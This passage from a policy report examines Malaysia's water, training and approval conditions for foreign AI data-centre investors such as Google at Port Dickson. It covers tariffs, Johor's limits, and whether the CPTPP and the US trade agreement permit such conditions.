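| Environmental approval, for some projects | Environmental Quality Act 1974; order of 2015 | Environmental impact assessment | Fine of up to RM1 million and up to five years in prison for going ahead without it |
| Water supply | SPAN guidelines and amended charges regulations, September 2025 | Technical standards; available supply | Less water or none; no published fine found |
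| Electricity supply | Agreement with TNB | Available supply; payment for grid upgrades | No connection; no published penalty found |

The federal task force on data centres coordinates the first step. The trade and digital ministers co-chaired its meeting on 21 July 2025 and planned a national Data Centre Framework for that October, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia new data centre framework and GBI tool* (2025). The framework was meant to coordinate policy rather than create new legal duties.

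The curb on data centres unrelated to AI also belongs to this step. Anwar told parliament in February 2026 that the curb had been in place for "one and a half years, almost two years", so it began around the middle of 2024. Amin reports no law, order or published definition of an AI project supporting the curb. Anwar said projects offering high technology and AI advances were "easily approved". The curb was therefore more of an advantage than a condition for a company like Google, because it removed competitors for the same power and water.

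The curb is also an indirect way to save resources. Anwar acknowledged in the same answer that AI data centres need a lot of electricity and water. Refusing other kinds of data centre reserves the supply for projects the government values more, but it doesn't make AI projects use less.

The government's power to refuse a project is clearer in practice than in law. The *Planning Guideline for Data Centre* (2024), from the federal town-planning department PLANMalaysia, outlines an investment process in which a federal digital investment office assesses incentives, grants, customs taxes and posts for foreign staff. The government has strong leverage because it can withhold these and because a large project also needs electricity from TNB. However, a rejected developer would have no published criteria with which to challenge the decision.

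Malaysia is drafting an AI Governance Bill, but its announced subjects are ethics, accountability, risk and the reporting of harm. Unless its scope changes, the bill will not put the water and training conditions into law.

### Tax breaks come with a water target

The Digital Ecosystem Acceleration Scheme (DESAC) is a federal tax incentive for data centres. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Data Centres Under the Environmental Spotlight* explains that a qualifying new company can get a tax allowance of up to 100% of its qualifying capital investment for five or ten years. At Malaysia's 24% corporate tax rate, a company with RM1 billion of qualifying investment could save up to RM240 million in tax if it earned enough taxable profit to use the whole allowance.

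In return, the company has to meet MITI's sustainability guidelines. The guidelines set a design target for hyperscale sites of 1.4 or less for power usage effectiveness. The water target in MITI's *Final Guidelines for Sustainable Data Centre* is 2.2 cubic metres per megawatt-hour of computing (2.2 litres per kilowatt-hour). The company must publish its actual rate every year and work towards 2.0 over ten years. These terms cover applications that MIDA receives up to 31 December 2027.

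The water target is easy to meet. A 100 MW site could use about 5.3 million litres a day at full load and still meet it, well above the 3.8 million implied by the central bank's comparison. Only the most water-intensive of the evaporative systems that Zhang and colleagues simulated would miss the target. Johor's approvals are much tighter, at roughly 1 litre per kilowatt-hour, so the water operator limits consumption more than the tax rule does.

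MITI's advice on water stress is even looser. As worded in Rajah & Tann Asia's *RT AI Toolkit*, the advice is to avoid water-stressed areas by "considering" others, which does not rule out building in a stressed area. Google had already started work at Elmina before MITI issued the guidelines.

A company that misses the terms may lose some or all of the allowance, but Rajah & Tann stress that the loss is not automatic. This matters little to Google, which says it is not seeking an allowance. MITI's measures cover energy, water and carbon, but not training. The scheme has tiers with their own conditions, which could easily include a minimum number of trained technicians, though this would bind only the companies that apply.

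### Planning and environmental permission

The federal cabinet approved PLANMalaysia's guideline on 8 October 2024. It covers data centres with a power capacity above one megavolt-ampere, roughly 1 MW, and gives states and councils a common reference. The council checks the zoning and design, decides the planning application and later certifies the finished building. The guideline does not cover how the data centre operates, so it is poorly suited to commitments that last decades, such as annual training.

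In the outline of the process, the labour department's only task is to register the workforce, and no agency is responsible for checking training plans.

The speed of the process also limits what a council can examine. The ordinary route takes 99 days, two faster routes take 29 and 22 days, and a temporary permit takes 33. In that time, a council can check whether a water operator has promised a supply, but it can hardly judge how a river will behave in a dry year.

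States can also set conditions when a developer wants to build on farmland, because the National Land Code lets them attach conditions to a land title when they change the land's permitted use. An owner who seriously breaches those conditions can eventually lose the land, which would be a much stronger sanction than losing a tax break. Google's Port Dickson site was farmland, so Negeri Sembilan probably had a chance to set such conditions.

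A project also needs an environmental impact assessment if it involves an activity listed in the 2015 order; size alone does not decide this. Starting such a project without approval carries a fine of RM100,000 to RM1 million and up to five years in prison. Rajah & Tann add that directors can be personally liable unless they show that they did not consent and took proper care. Prison is the more serious threat, since RM1 million is trivial for a company spending billions.

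Under the environmental act, discharging waste into inland waters without a licence also carries a fine of up to RM10 million, which could matter to operators that drain mineral-heavy water from cooling towers. *Strict environmental conditions imposed on data centres, says Anwar* (The Star, 2026) reports Anwar as saying that strict environmental conditions were "in place", and he may have had rules like these in mind. These rules legally bind companies to limit damage, but don't require them to build anything for their neighbours.

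### The water application

Two federal documents took effect on 1 September 2025. The first is SPAN's Water Supply Guidelines for Data Centre Development. Akmal Nasrullah Mohd Nasir, then the deputy water minister, told the upper house of parliament that they set technical requirements from planning through to operation, including international standards. Bernama's *Data centre demand will not cause domestic water tariff hike* (2025) quotes him as saying that operators were "encouraged" to recycle water, harvest rain and install efficient cooling. That wording does not oblige operators to take these measures, and Akmal described no penalty.

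SPAN wanted firmer rules, which suggests it did not consider the guidelines sufficient. Three days after they took effect, its chairman, Abdul Kadir Mohd Din, announced a study of water use at every data centre in Malaysia. The Star's *Study on all data centres water use being done, says SPAN* (2025) reported that the results would allow strict rules limiting each centre to the types of water allocated to it.

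The second document is an amendment to the regulations on water deposits, fees and charges. Unlike the guidelines, it has legal force, and it requires data centres to pay a capital contribution. *Water supply to data centres only 21% to 28% of initial requests* (Choy, 2025) reports that this contribution covers construction of the supply system from a designated connection point to the site. The law therefore makes data centres pay mainly for their own link to the network, rather than for a new reservoir or treatment plant upstream, which is a much larger expense.

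Operators usually reduce what a developer asks for:

| State and year | Data centres | Requested (MLD) | Allocated (MLD) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selangor, 2024 | 9 | 5.71 | 1.61 | 28% |
| Johor, 2024 | 13 | 29.1 | 6.10 | 21% |
| Johor, November 2026 | 19 | 73.1 | 21.3 | 29% |

Johor's water allocation more than tripled in two years while the number of sites rose by less than half, so the average site now gets over twice as much as in 2024. The state still refuses most of the volume requested.

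Planning permissions have far outpaced water approvals. By 2024 SPAN had received 101 applications from Johor, Selangor and Negeri Sembilan and approved 45 of them, for a total of 142 MLD. In November 2025 the water minister, Fadillah Yusof, projected demand of about 514 MLD in the same three states by 2030, based on planning permissions. SPAN may have approved more since 2024, and some projects will never open. Even so, the projected demand is more than three times the approved volume, which is good evidence that councils have let projects proceed without a secure supply.

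In January 2025, SPAN raised the possibility of directing states, in a worst case, to prioritise the general population over data centres, according to Twentytwo13's *Ensure enough water supply before approving data centre development*. This is credible for treated water, because SPAN controls licensed operators, but not for rivers.

### The electricity agreement

The last major approval is a contract, the supply agreement with TNB. By September 2025 data-centre operators had signed agreements for more than 7 GW, on top of completed projects. Approved capacity has kept growing and reached 12.3 GW by August 2026 (The Star, *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told*, 2026). Fadillah expected demand to peak at 8.39 GW by 2030, about two-thirds of the approved capacity.

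Akmal said that developers would bear the full cost of upgrading the power grid and water network for data centres, an approach he called "user pays". The arrangement is more developed for electricity than for water, because each large electricity customer signs an agreement and belongs to a special price category. But it protects other customers only if operators pay for the capacity they reserve as well as the power they use. Otherwise TNB could build for 12.3 GW and collect revenue on much less. Akmal's claim also seems inconsistent with the government funding for grid connections that TNB's chairman mentioned in June 2026.

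### The refusal reported on 23 November

The toughest version of the water test is a threat to refuse new data centres that cannot secure enough water. Saidina reported it two days before Anwar's interview. The report's summary names neither the official responsible nor the legal power behind the threat, so it cannot be treated as any particular ministry's rule.

The state, the council, the water operator or MITI could each carry out the threat by withholding its approval, but none is known to have published a rule in those terms.

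The official position had hardened quickly over the previous months. In July MITI promised to check that there was enough energy and water for the public and local industry before approving projects, according to The Star's *Government to approve data centre projects only if energy, water supply are* (2026). In October Abdul Rahman suggested that data centres near reservoirs might have to find their own water. By late November companies had to prove their supply or face refusal, and then Anwar described building water infrastructure as a condition already in force.

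In February 2026 MITI told parliament that no data-centre investment had been deferred, or was at risk of being deferred, because of water supply (Bernama's *No postponement of data centre investments due to water supply constraints* (2026)). MITI meant this as reassurance, but it also implies that authorities had been reducing allocations instead of turning developers away.

Santiago, the former SPAN chairman, asked how data centres would find their own water, given that state operators supply treated drinking water (Palansamy). The alternatives are rivers, groundwater and reclaimed water. Mohd Fadhil Md Din, an academic at Universiti Teknologi Malaysia, has urged companies in Johor to explore groundwater (Jusid and Mustafa, *Expert urges data centres to invest in own water sources*, 2026). But states control groundwater as well as most rivers. Pushing data centres off the public network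 would make them rely less on the supply SPAN regulates and more on the state governments that the federal trade minister accuses of making promises too freely.

Abdul Rahman's proposal also differs from Google's plant in Port Dickson. He wanted data centres to draw water only for their own operations, not for resale, but the plant will also serve the public. If his proposal had been a firm rule, Google would have needed an exception or a different legal basis.

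### Johor's limits and reclaimed water

Johor has the most specific rules on sites and cooling. In November 2025 it stopped approving Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centres. New sites also had to use reclaimed water from Syarikat Air Johor and stay away from housing estates and commercial areas, according to W.Media's *Johor stops approving Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centers* (2025). The state had approved 51 projects by then.

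Johor's ban on lower-tier data centres may save much less water than the state suggests. The state justified the ban by saying that these centres use 200 times as much water as Tier 3 and 4 centres, which typically need 200,000 litres a day. But in the industry standard that PLANMalaysia describes, the tiers measure reliability. A Tier 1 site has a single path for power and cooling and may be down for 28.8 hours a year, while a Tier 4 site has full backup and may be down for only 24 minutes. A site's tier doesn't determine whether it evaporates water to cool itself, and most hyperscale companies want high reliability anyway.

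Johor's own figures also raise doubts. Its 19 operating centres are approved to use an average of 1.1 million litres a day each, over five times the supposed norm for the better tiers. A limit on litres per kilowatt-hour would target water use directly and be harder to meet by relabelling a design.

The reclaimed-water requirement is more useful, because it directs data centres away from drinking water whatever their tier. The federal government followed with a National Reclaimed Water Policy in June 2026 (Osman, *Kerajaan perkenalkan Dasar Air Tebus Guna Nasional*, 2026). A policy can guide ministries and operators, but it binds a company only through something enforceable, such as a planning condition or a supply contract. The policy also needs more treatment plants, since the one at Setia Alam could supply only about one 100 MW site that uses evaporative cooling.

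### What the special tariffs achieve

States have found it easier to charge data centres more for water than to make them build anything:

| Place | Price per cubic metre (1,000 litres) | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Johor | RM5.33 | August 2025 |
| Selangor | RM5.31 | 1 September 2025 |
| Penang | In line with Selangor | By July 2026 |

Johor set its rate specifically for data centres (The Star, *Johor's water tariff adjustment*, 2025), though the same round of increases also applied to households using more than 35 cubic metres a month. The head of Pahang's water company expected around RM5 to become normal in every state. He told Asia News Network that SPAN would not allow a "downhill race" in which states attract data centres with cheaper water. Because the rates are published, the tariff is closer to Anwar's minimum-wage example than his AI conditions are.

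The water tariff of RM5.33 per cubic metre is too low to change how a company cools its computers. A 100 MW site using 3.8 million litres a day would pay about RM7.4 million a year. If dry cooling removed that bill but added 0.1 to the site's power usage effectiveness, the extra 10 MW would cost about RM39 million a year at 45 sen per kilowatt-hour, roughly the peninsula's average base rate. Water would have to cost around RM28 per cubic metre for the switch to pay for itself. That figure would be lower for a dry cooler that needed less extra power, but the current tariff would still mainly raise money.

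Electricity has a special tariff category, Ultra High Voltage, for data centres connected at high and extra-high voltages. TNB's new tariff structure took effect in July 2025, within a regulatory period that runs to the end of 2027. Akmal gave no rate for the category when he described it to parliament.

### Charging more or requiring construction

The main difference between a high tariff and a duty to build is who loses money if the data centre never uses the water:

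| Method | Who pays first | Who loses if demand never arrives | Who owns the works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special tariff | Water operator or state | Operator, other customers or taxpayers | Operator or public asset owner |
| Capital contribution | Developer, for the local link | Developer for the link, operator for works upstream | Normally the water operator or public asset owner |
| Construction by the company | The company | The company, though the state inherits the running costs | The state, at Port Dickson |

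Johor shows the risk of relying on a tariff. In late 2024 the state said its water company would build four treatment plants for RM1.41 billion to meet growing demand from data centres, according to Free Malaysia Today. If the 19 operating centres used all the treated water Johor has approved, they would pay about RM41 million a year. At that rate, sales would take 34 years to match the construction cost, before running expenses. If demand reached the 384 MLD that Fadillah projects for Johor in 2030, annual sales would be almost RM750 million and would match the construction cost in about two years.

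So the tariff works well if the expected customers arrive. In January 2026 a Malay press article carried by TNB reported that operators in Johor were using only about 40% of the water they had booked. It also gave the water company's estimate that the state needed another 1,000 MLD by 2030 for industrial growth. A public water operator that builds this extra capacity could lose heavily if customers keep using so little of what they book.

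Fadillah told parliament that the capital contribution and the tariff together were enough to fund construction and maintenance. This is plausible for the link from the network to the site, but less convincing for new plants and reservoirs. He also said there was no revenue estimate yet because most of the data centres were still being planned.

Requiring a company to build the water plant moves the early risk to the company and, as at Port Dickson, can leave the state owning the plant. But this suits only very large investors and gives them a reason to demand priority over the water. The state also has to check that the company is not just paying its water bill in advance. Under Gamuda's split of the Port Dickson water, the campus share would cost about RM94 million a year at RM5.30 per cubic metre, so Google's RM651 million equals about seven years of that bill. The construction money is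 a substantial extra if Google also pays the full tariff, but if the state gives it discounted water in return, the discount could cancel out that contribution within a decade.

A minimum annual payment, due whether or not the data centre uses the water, would give the water operator much of the same protection without a new plant for every investor. It would also discourage developers from reserving several times the water they need.

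### Complaints about unequal treatment

The recorded complaints are more about priority and fairness than about secret contracts. In November 2025 a sand-dredging pond in Johor collapsed and polluted the Johor River, cutting the water supply to 455,499 accounts. The data centres kept running, but Akmal denied that the authorities had favoured them, saying the centres had reserves and had bought water using their own tankers, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Data centres in Johor buying own water, says govt* (2025).

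His answer is reasonable, since a company that stores water should cope better with a cut. But he prefaced it with "I was made to understand", which suggests he was repeating what others had told him. He also did not say who had supplied the tankers while ordinary customers went without water.

Residents of Kota Damansara, a suburb in Selangor, got seven days to object to a proposed data centre, although the planning act gives them 21. The council made the developer correct the notice and extend the period, and the developer's consultant later withdrew the application. The law worked better here than it did for users of the Johor River because it gave residents a specific right and the council enforced it.

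Complaints can also go unresolved because responsibility is split between the federal and state governments. When a senator raised public concern about groundwater use by a data centre at Port Dickson, Akmal replied that groundwater was a state matter and that objectors should go to the state. He was right about the constitution, but a resident who has heard the prime minister describe national conditions on water could fairly expect a federal minister to answer for them.

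State governments reply that they examine every project. Selangor says each one faces strict conditions before approval (Mohd Noor, *Pusat data di Selangor tidak ganggu bekalan air, elektrik rakyat*, 2026). Johor's chief minister, Onn Hafiz Ghazi, says the state judges each centre's needs against local infrastructure and considers its technology (Berita Harian, *Kesejahteraan penduduk Johor tidak dikorbankan demi pelaburan*, 2026). Case-by-case review makes sense because supply may be ample in one district and short in the next, but it makes favouritism hard to detect when outsiders cannot compare the terms. Air Selangor has kept Google's request at Elmina confidential, and the volumes Johor gave its assembly in November 2026 were totals for all 19 centres, so residents cannot tell how much each company received.

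## Do trade agreements allow such conditions?

Trade agreements probably allow both the water and training conditions. The Trans-Pacific trade pact, which has bound Malaysia since 2022, expressly lets a government require foreign investors to train workers, and its list of banned requirements does not cover building waterworks. Malaysia's October 2025 trade agreement with the United States is not in force, and its main articles would not rule out either condition if it were. These conclusions are inferred from the wording of the treaties, because no lawyer or official is known to have tested Anwar's conditions against either one. Malaysia would be more likely to conflict with these agreements if it demanded Google's technology, required purchases of Malaysian goods, or demanded money only from US companies.

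### Why states limit each other's conditions

An investment condition, called a performance requirement in trade law, can take business away from other countries. If Malaysia made Google buy Malaysian servers, a server maker in Taiwan or Japan would lose the order, and its government might respond with a similar rule. Each country may gain from its own conditions but lose overall when every country imposes them, so governments agree to give up the most damaging kinds together.

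Investors also worry that a government will demand more after they build. Google could choose Thailand over Malaysia before construction, but it cannot move a finished campus, so the host government has a stronger bargaining position once the money is spent. A treaty that limits later demands makes the government's original offer more believable.

Critics such as the economist Ha-Joon Chang reply that today's rich countries used many of these tools when they were poorer. Malaysia used local-content rules to build up a car industry. The treaties ban conditions that divert trade or force investors to hand over technology, but leave governments fairly free to ask for training and construction.

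### What the Trans-Pacific pact bans

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) took over most of the text of an earlier pact, the TPP, after the United States withdrew in 2017. Its members suspended some of the investment chapter but kept Article 9.10, on performance requirements. The article, in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, treats a condition of investing or operating differently from a condition attached to an "advantage", such as a tax break:

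| Requirement | As a condition of investing or operating | In return for an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a set level of local content, or buy local goods | Banned | Banned |
| Tie imports or local sales to exports | Banned | Banned |
| Export a set share of output | Banned | Not on the list |
| Transfer a particular technology | Banned | Not on the list |
| Use local technology, or avoid a particular technology | Banned, with exceptions | Not on the list |
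| Train or employ local workers | Allowed, if it requires no transfer of technology | Allowed |
| Build or expand facilities | Not on the list | Allowed |

Under paragraph 5, the bans apply only to the requirements listed in the article. A government can therefore impose any other condition without breaching Article 9.10, although another article might still prohibit it.

Paragraph 3 lets a government tie an advantage to a requirement to "train or employ workers" or "construct or expand particular facilities". It covers only advantages, and Google says it is not seeking a tax break. If Malaysia's leverage over Google is permission to build and connect to water and power, the condition looks more like a requirement than a term attached to an advantage. Malaysia would then have to defend its policy under paragraph 4, which protects training requirements, and the closed list in paragraph 5.

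The article also prevents a government from enforcing a "commitment or undertaking" to do anything that it bans governments from requiring outright. Demanding technology is banned in this way, so if Google volunteered to provide it, Malaysia could not hold the company to that promise. Malaysia could enforce Google's pledge to train 800,000 people, as long as the training stays within paragraph 4.

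### Testing the water condition

On this reading, an instruction to build a reservoir and treatment plant would be lawful under Article 9.10. But if Negeri Sembilan required Malaysian-made pipes and pumps, it would breach the article's ban on making investors buy local goods, which applies even when they get a tax break in return. Google's decision to hire Gamuda, a Malaysian builder, raises no such problem if it was a commercial choice, because paragraph 6 exempts private contracts unless the government required their terms.

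Johor's rule that investors use reclaimed water from the state's water company is a harder case. If reclaimed water counts as a good, Johor is requiring investors to buy goods from a local seller. Malaysia would have a strong defence in paragraph 3(d), which exempts measures related to conserving exhaustible natural resources as long as they are not arbitrary or a disguised restriction on trade. Keeping drinking water for households during a drought fits that exemption well.

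A ban on evaporative cooling could also conflict with the article, which restricts rules that prevent an investor from using "a particular technology". An exception for legitimate public welfare objectives would probably allow the ban. A limit on litres per kilowatt-hour would be safer, since the company could still choose its equipment.

### Testing the training condition

Paragraph 4 allows Malaysia to require training unless the training forces the company to transfer "a particular technology, production process or other proprietary knowledge". Introductory AI courses and technician training easily meet this condition. Paying for Malaysians to take doctorates in computer science would also meet it, because general expertise is not proprietary to Google.

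The limit matters if Malaysia pursues Anwar's larger aim of developing its own technology. A rule that Google must employ 100 Malaysian chip engineers looks acceptable, but one making it teach them the confidential design of its AI chips so that they could build a Malaysian version would not be. Many conditions could fall between these two examples, because engineers pick up useful knowledge on any serious project. A tribunal would have to decide whether the condition required a transfer of technology or only made some learning likely.

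Malaysia would have more freedom to set conditions if it offered companies an advantage in return. The CPTPP prohibits fewer conditions in that case, and technology transfer is not among them, so the agreement appears to permit a tax break for companies that share technology. Companies that value their secrets more than the tax break could decline it.

### Conditions for foreigners only

Anwar spoke of conditions on *foreign* AI investors, and singling them out may create a bigger legal problem than the water or training requirements themselves. Article 9.4 requires Malaysia to treat investors from other CPTPP countries no less favourably than its own "in like circumstances". If a Japanese company had to build a treatment plant and a Malaysian competitor with a similar data centre did not, the Japanese company would have a plausible complaint.

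The phrase "like circumstances" leaves some flexibility. A 500 MW campus that cools by evaporating water is not in the same position as a 10 MW site with dry coolers, whoever owns them. The easiest solution would be to apply the condition to every data centre that uses more than a set amount of water. Large foreign companies would still bear most of the cost because they use the most water, not because they are foreign.

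The rules bind Malaysia's states as well as the federal government. Article 9.2 covers central, regional and local authorities, along with bodies that exercise powers delegated by those authorities. Johor is therefore bound by Article 9.10 even though the state, not the federal government, controls land there.

### What Malaysia's reservations can change

Each member can list exceptions to these rules in two annexes. Annex I protects existing measures that break the rules, and later amendments may not make them less compliant. Anwar's conditions are too new to qualify. Annex II lets a member keep measures that break the rules, or adopt new ones, in the sectors and activities it names.

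A reservation can only add to Malaysia's freedom, so the water and training conditions don't need one if Article 9.10 already permits them. Malaysia's reservations in Annex II would matter for a stricter policy, such as compulsory local content or a rule that favoured Malaysian data-centre owners. Whether they allowed such a policy would depend on the exact sector and wording.

### Could Google sue?

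The United States is not a CPTPP member, but Article 9.10 also protects investments from non-members, so Malaysia has a duty to the other members not to impose a banned requirement on Google. This does not give Google a right to sue, because only an investor from a member country can bring an arbitration claim against Malaysia under the chapter.

Google might qualify for protection through Raiden APAC, which owns its affiliate Pearl Computing. Raiden appears to be a Singapore company, and Singapore is a member. But Article 9.15 lets Malaysia deny protection to a company owned by investors from non-member countries if it has no substantial business in any member country other than Malaysia. Protection would therefore depend on what Raiden itself does in Singapore, not on Google's large presence there.

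A claim over the water contract would be harder still. The original TPP let investors arbitrate breaches of certain investment agreements with a central government, but the CPTPP's members suspended those provisions. Google would normally have to use Malaysian courts or whatever method the contract provided. Google is fairly unlikely to bring any claim while it is publicly promoting the waterworks as its own contribution.

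### Why the WTO rules reach little of this

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Trade-Related Investment Measures, in force since 1995, applies only to measures that affect trade in goods. It bans conditions such as making a factory use local parts or limiting its imports to the value of its exports, and a requirement to build a reservoir or teach people to use AI does neither of these things.

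The agreement would apply if Malaysia required data centres to buy locally made servers, cooling equipment or pipes. Such a requirement would be Malaysia's strongest option for supporting its electronics factories, but it is also the one that WTO rules and the CPTPP most clearly prohibit.

### The US agreement: signed but not in force

Anwar and President Donald Trump signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Malaysia made concessions on trade and technology to protect itself from higher US tariffs. The agreement quickly became unpopular in Malaysia, where critics called it rushed and one-sided. By January 2026, Anwar and trade minister Johari had both signalled that they wanted to renegotiate, according to Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs*.

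On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law Trump had used did not authorise tariffs. Nation Thailand's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026) reported that in mid-March Johari called the agreement "null and void", not just on hold. Malaysia was the only country with such an agreement to say so. But The Diplomat's *Malaysia Has Not Informed US of Withdrawal From Trade Deal* (2026) reported that Malaysia had not told Washington it was withdrawing, and Johari soon appeared to back away from his statement.

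Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* argues that the ruling removed the legal instrument on which the whole agreement depended. That explains well why Malaysia lost interest, since it had made concessions for relief from a tariff that turned out to be unlawful, but it does not show that the agreement has ended. Under Article 7.5 (World Trade Institute, *Malaysia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*), a party ends the agreement by giving written notice, which takes effect after 180 days.

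The agreement is also not yet in force. Under Article 7.2, it takes effect 60 days after the two governments exchange written notices that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. It was still unratified in June, and in July Johari promised assessments and talks with members of parliament before any decision on ratification (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026). There is no sign that the governments have exchanged notices since then.

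Both governments still use the agreement when it suits them. The United States took account of Malaysia's promise to ban imports made with forced labour when it set the additional 10% tariff announced on 24 July, according to Astro Awani's *Tarif AS ke atas barangan Malaysia boleh cecah 28 peratus*. Johari, who had declared the agreement void in March, told parliament on 1 December that it committed Washington to a tariff of no more than 19%. The text gives his position weak support, because Article 7.4 lets either side impose additional tariffs to remedy unfair trade practices.

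### Would its technology clause affect training?

Article 3.4 of MITI's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)* would stop Malaysia from requiring US companies to transfer or "provide access to" particular technology, source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business. The ministry says companies cannot be forced to surrender their intellectual property but may share it voluntarily through commercial agreements. MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) adds that Malaysia has accepted similar terms in other trade agreements.

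Ordinary training would therefore probably be safe, but this is an inference, since neither the article nor the ministry's explanation mentions it. The US agreement is a little riskier for Malaysia than the CPTPP because it has no paragraph expressly protecting training, and its phrase "provide access to" is broader than "transfer". A compulsory placement that let Malaysian engineers read Google's source code could breach the agreement even if they took nothing away.

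The article also forbids conditions that make US companies use a particular technology. Malaysia could still ask Google to build waterworks, but ordering it to install a specific cooling system might be open to challenge.

### Would it block an AI fund?

The agreement is a bigger obstacle to the AI wealth fund Anwar has floated. According to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, Malaysia agreed not to make US social media platforms and online service providers "pay into Malaysia's domestic fund". That description sounds broad enough to cover an AI fund, but the promise was not written with one in mind. SoyaCincau (2025) links it to an existing 6% contribution that companies had to make to operate in Malaysia.

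Read narrowly, the promise would leave Malaysia free to create a different fund. The US government could argue that the promise was meant to stop compulsory payments by US technology companies, whatever the fund is called. The singular "Malaysia's domestic fund" favours the narrow reading, but that wording comes from a press summary, which is poor evidence of the detailed terms.

A levy would also have to satisfy Article 3.1, which bars digital services taxes, or similar taxes, that discriminate against US companies "in law or in fact". USTR's summary says Malaysia will refrain from digital services taxes, while MITI says Malaysia may keep them if they are fair and do not single out US companies. The article's wording supports MITI's reading. But an AI levy with a threshold so high that only Google, Microsoft and Amazon paid it could still discriminate "in fact", even if it named no company.

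Using ordinary tax revenue or buying stakes in local projects at market price would avoid most of these problems, because neither requires a special payment from US cloud companies.

### The tariff threat matters more than the treaty text

Malaysia has a practical reason to be careful even though the agreement is not in force. In November USTR (2026) found that industrial overcapacity in 14 economies burdened US commerce, a finding that allows it to impose tariffs under Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974. It has indicated a rate of 18 to 25% for Malaysia, on top of the existing 10%. Malaysia has until the first quarter of 2027 to argue for a total rate of at most 19%, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027* (2026).

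Malaysia exported RM198.65 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. If all of these goods faced a total tariff of 28% instead of 19%, the duty would rise by almost RM18 billion a year. The real increase would be smaller because some goods would be exempt and others would stop selling, but it would still be far more than the RM651 million Google is spending on water. US importers would initially pay the duty.

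The US government is not known to have objected to the water or training conditions, and the current tariff dispute concerns manufacturing. But US negotiators could raise the conditions in the tariff talks without proving that Malaysia had broken a treaty. They are unlikely to object to a training programme that Google already advertises, but would be much more likely to object if Malaysia announced a compulsory levy on US AI companies during the talks.

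## Did the conditions change what Google did?

Malaysia probably persuaded Google to share its waterworks at Port Dickson with the public, but Google would very likely have paid for a water supply there anyway. There is less evidence that the training condition changed anything, because Google was running courses in Malaysia years before Anwar called training a prerequisite.

### The contract came before the condition

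- **January 2025:** Gamuda and the state body MBINS sign a memorandum for a plant that can treat 65 million litres a day (MLD), a quarter of it for households.
- **2 May 2025:** Google's affiliate Pearl Computing hires Gamuda to build the plant and an off-river reservoir.
- **2 November 2026:** Google announces that it is funding the works.
- **25 November 2026:** Anwar cites Google as an example of Malaysia's firm conditions.

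Anwar's public statement therefore can't have caused the project, though a private demand before May 2025 could have. On 1 December he said it had been his idea for Google to pay for waterworks in Negeri Sembilan, which would supply its data centre and leave the rest of the water for residents, AsiaOne reported. That claim is more specific, but milder, than saying Malaysia imposed a condition.

By Anwar's account, the talks with Google began around the end of 2024 or start of 2025. The Star's *Negri Sembilan to get 158ha data centre campus* (2025) dates Gamuda's statement on the memorandum to 9 January 2025. The plant could have been Anwar's idea, but only if he raised it very early in the talks. The state and Gamuda could just as easily have planned it themselves to attract a large customer.

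Malaysia is more likely to have obtained the reservoir by negotiating. Gamuda's account of the January memorandum mentions only a treatment plant. In March 2025, at an event with Anwar, the state's chief minister, Aminuddin, asked for federal help with off-river storage on the Linggi. *Gamuda sells Port Dickson land, secures RM1b data centre works* (Nehru, 2025) reports that by May, Pearl's contract included storage to keep the supply stable in dry seasons. This sequence fits Anwar's account well. But Gamuda may have left the reservoir out of its January statement, and a company planning a large water-cooled campus would want storage for its own use.

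### What had anyone required by May 2025?

No known published rule obliged Google to build the plant. MITI's December 2024 guidelines offered only advice on water-stressed areas and made reclaimed water optional, according to a summary by Rajah & Tann Asia. In January 2025 SPAN was still only making recommendations. It wanted the federal and state governments to build reservoirs together, and gave data centres three to five years to move to alternative water sources, according to Twentytwo13. SPAN's guidelines and the new connection charges took effect four months after Google's affiliate signed.

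SPAN could only advise data centres that took river water, as its chairman acknowledged in September 2025 (The Star). The state government was in a much stronger position at Port Dickson. Gamuda agreed to buy farmland there in December 2024, and Nehru reports that the land had industrial status by the time it was sold to Pearl. If the state approved that change between the two deals, it did so at about the time it was negotiating the memorandum and could have asked for a share of the water in return, but there is no public record that it asked.

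The shortage of treated water may have influenced Google more than any rule. Free Malaysia Today reported that data centres in Johor, Selangor and Negeri Sembilan had requested 808 MLD by 2024 and received approval for 142 MLD. Under Gamuda's split, the Port Dickson campus would get 48.75 MLD, about a third of the total approved for data centres in the three states. Google could hardly have expected the existing network to provide that much in a district with frequent supply disruptions, so it had to build a new supply, use much less water or go elsewhere.

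Google's plans in Selangor also suggest that local water supply mattered more than a national condition. At Elmina, Google asked the public operator for treated water, and it is not known to have announced waterworks for its new campuses at Puncak Alam or Serendah. According to Rajah & Tann Asia, its first project to replenish water in Malaysia is restoring a lake in Petaling Jaya. If Malaysia required every foreign AI investor to build water-supply infrastructure, Google would presumably have to build some in Selangor too.

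### Google's water pledges

Google pays for water projects in many places where no prime minister has asked it to. *Google vows $500M for local water projects amid data center push* (Willson, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Google had pledged US$500 million for local water and wastewater projects. Google describes the sum as more than US$500 million committed "to date", so it had already committed at least part of the money. If the total includes the US$160 million for Port Dickson, that project makes up almost a third of it.

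The company has made five water commitments:

- to replenish more water than it consumes by 2030
- to help modernise local water and wastewater systems
- to use air cooling or recycled water where the local source is at high risk
- to report its water use every year
- to look for alternatives to fresh water, such as treated wastewater

Replenishment means funding projects that save water or return it to nature, such as restoring wetlands or finding leaks. Google's water consumption rose 34% to 10.9 billion gallons in 2025, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026), while its projects replenished about 7.7 billion gallons, or 78% of its freshwater consumption (Google's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*). These are global totals, which can improve even as the condition of a particular river gets worse. Kirsten James of the sustainability nonprofit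 Ceres welcomed the new spending but told Willson that Google should explain how its projects would measurably protect supplies in water-stressed regions.

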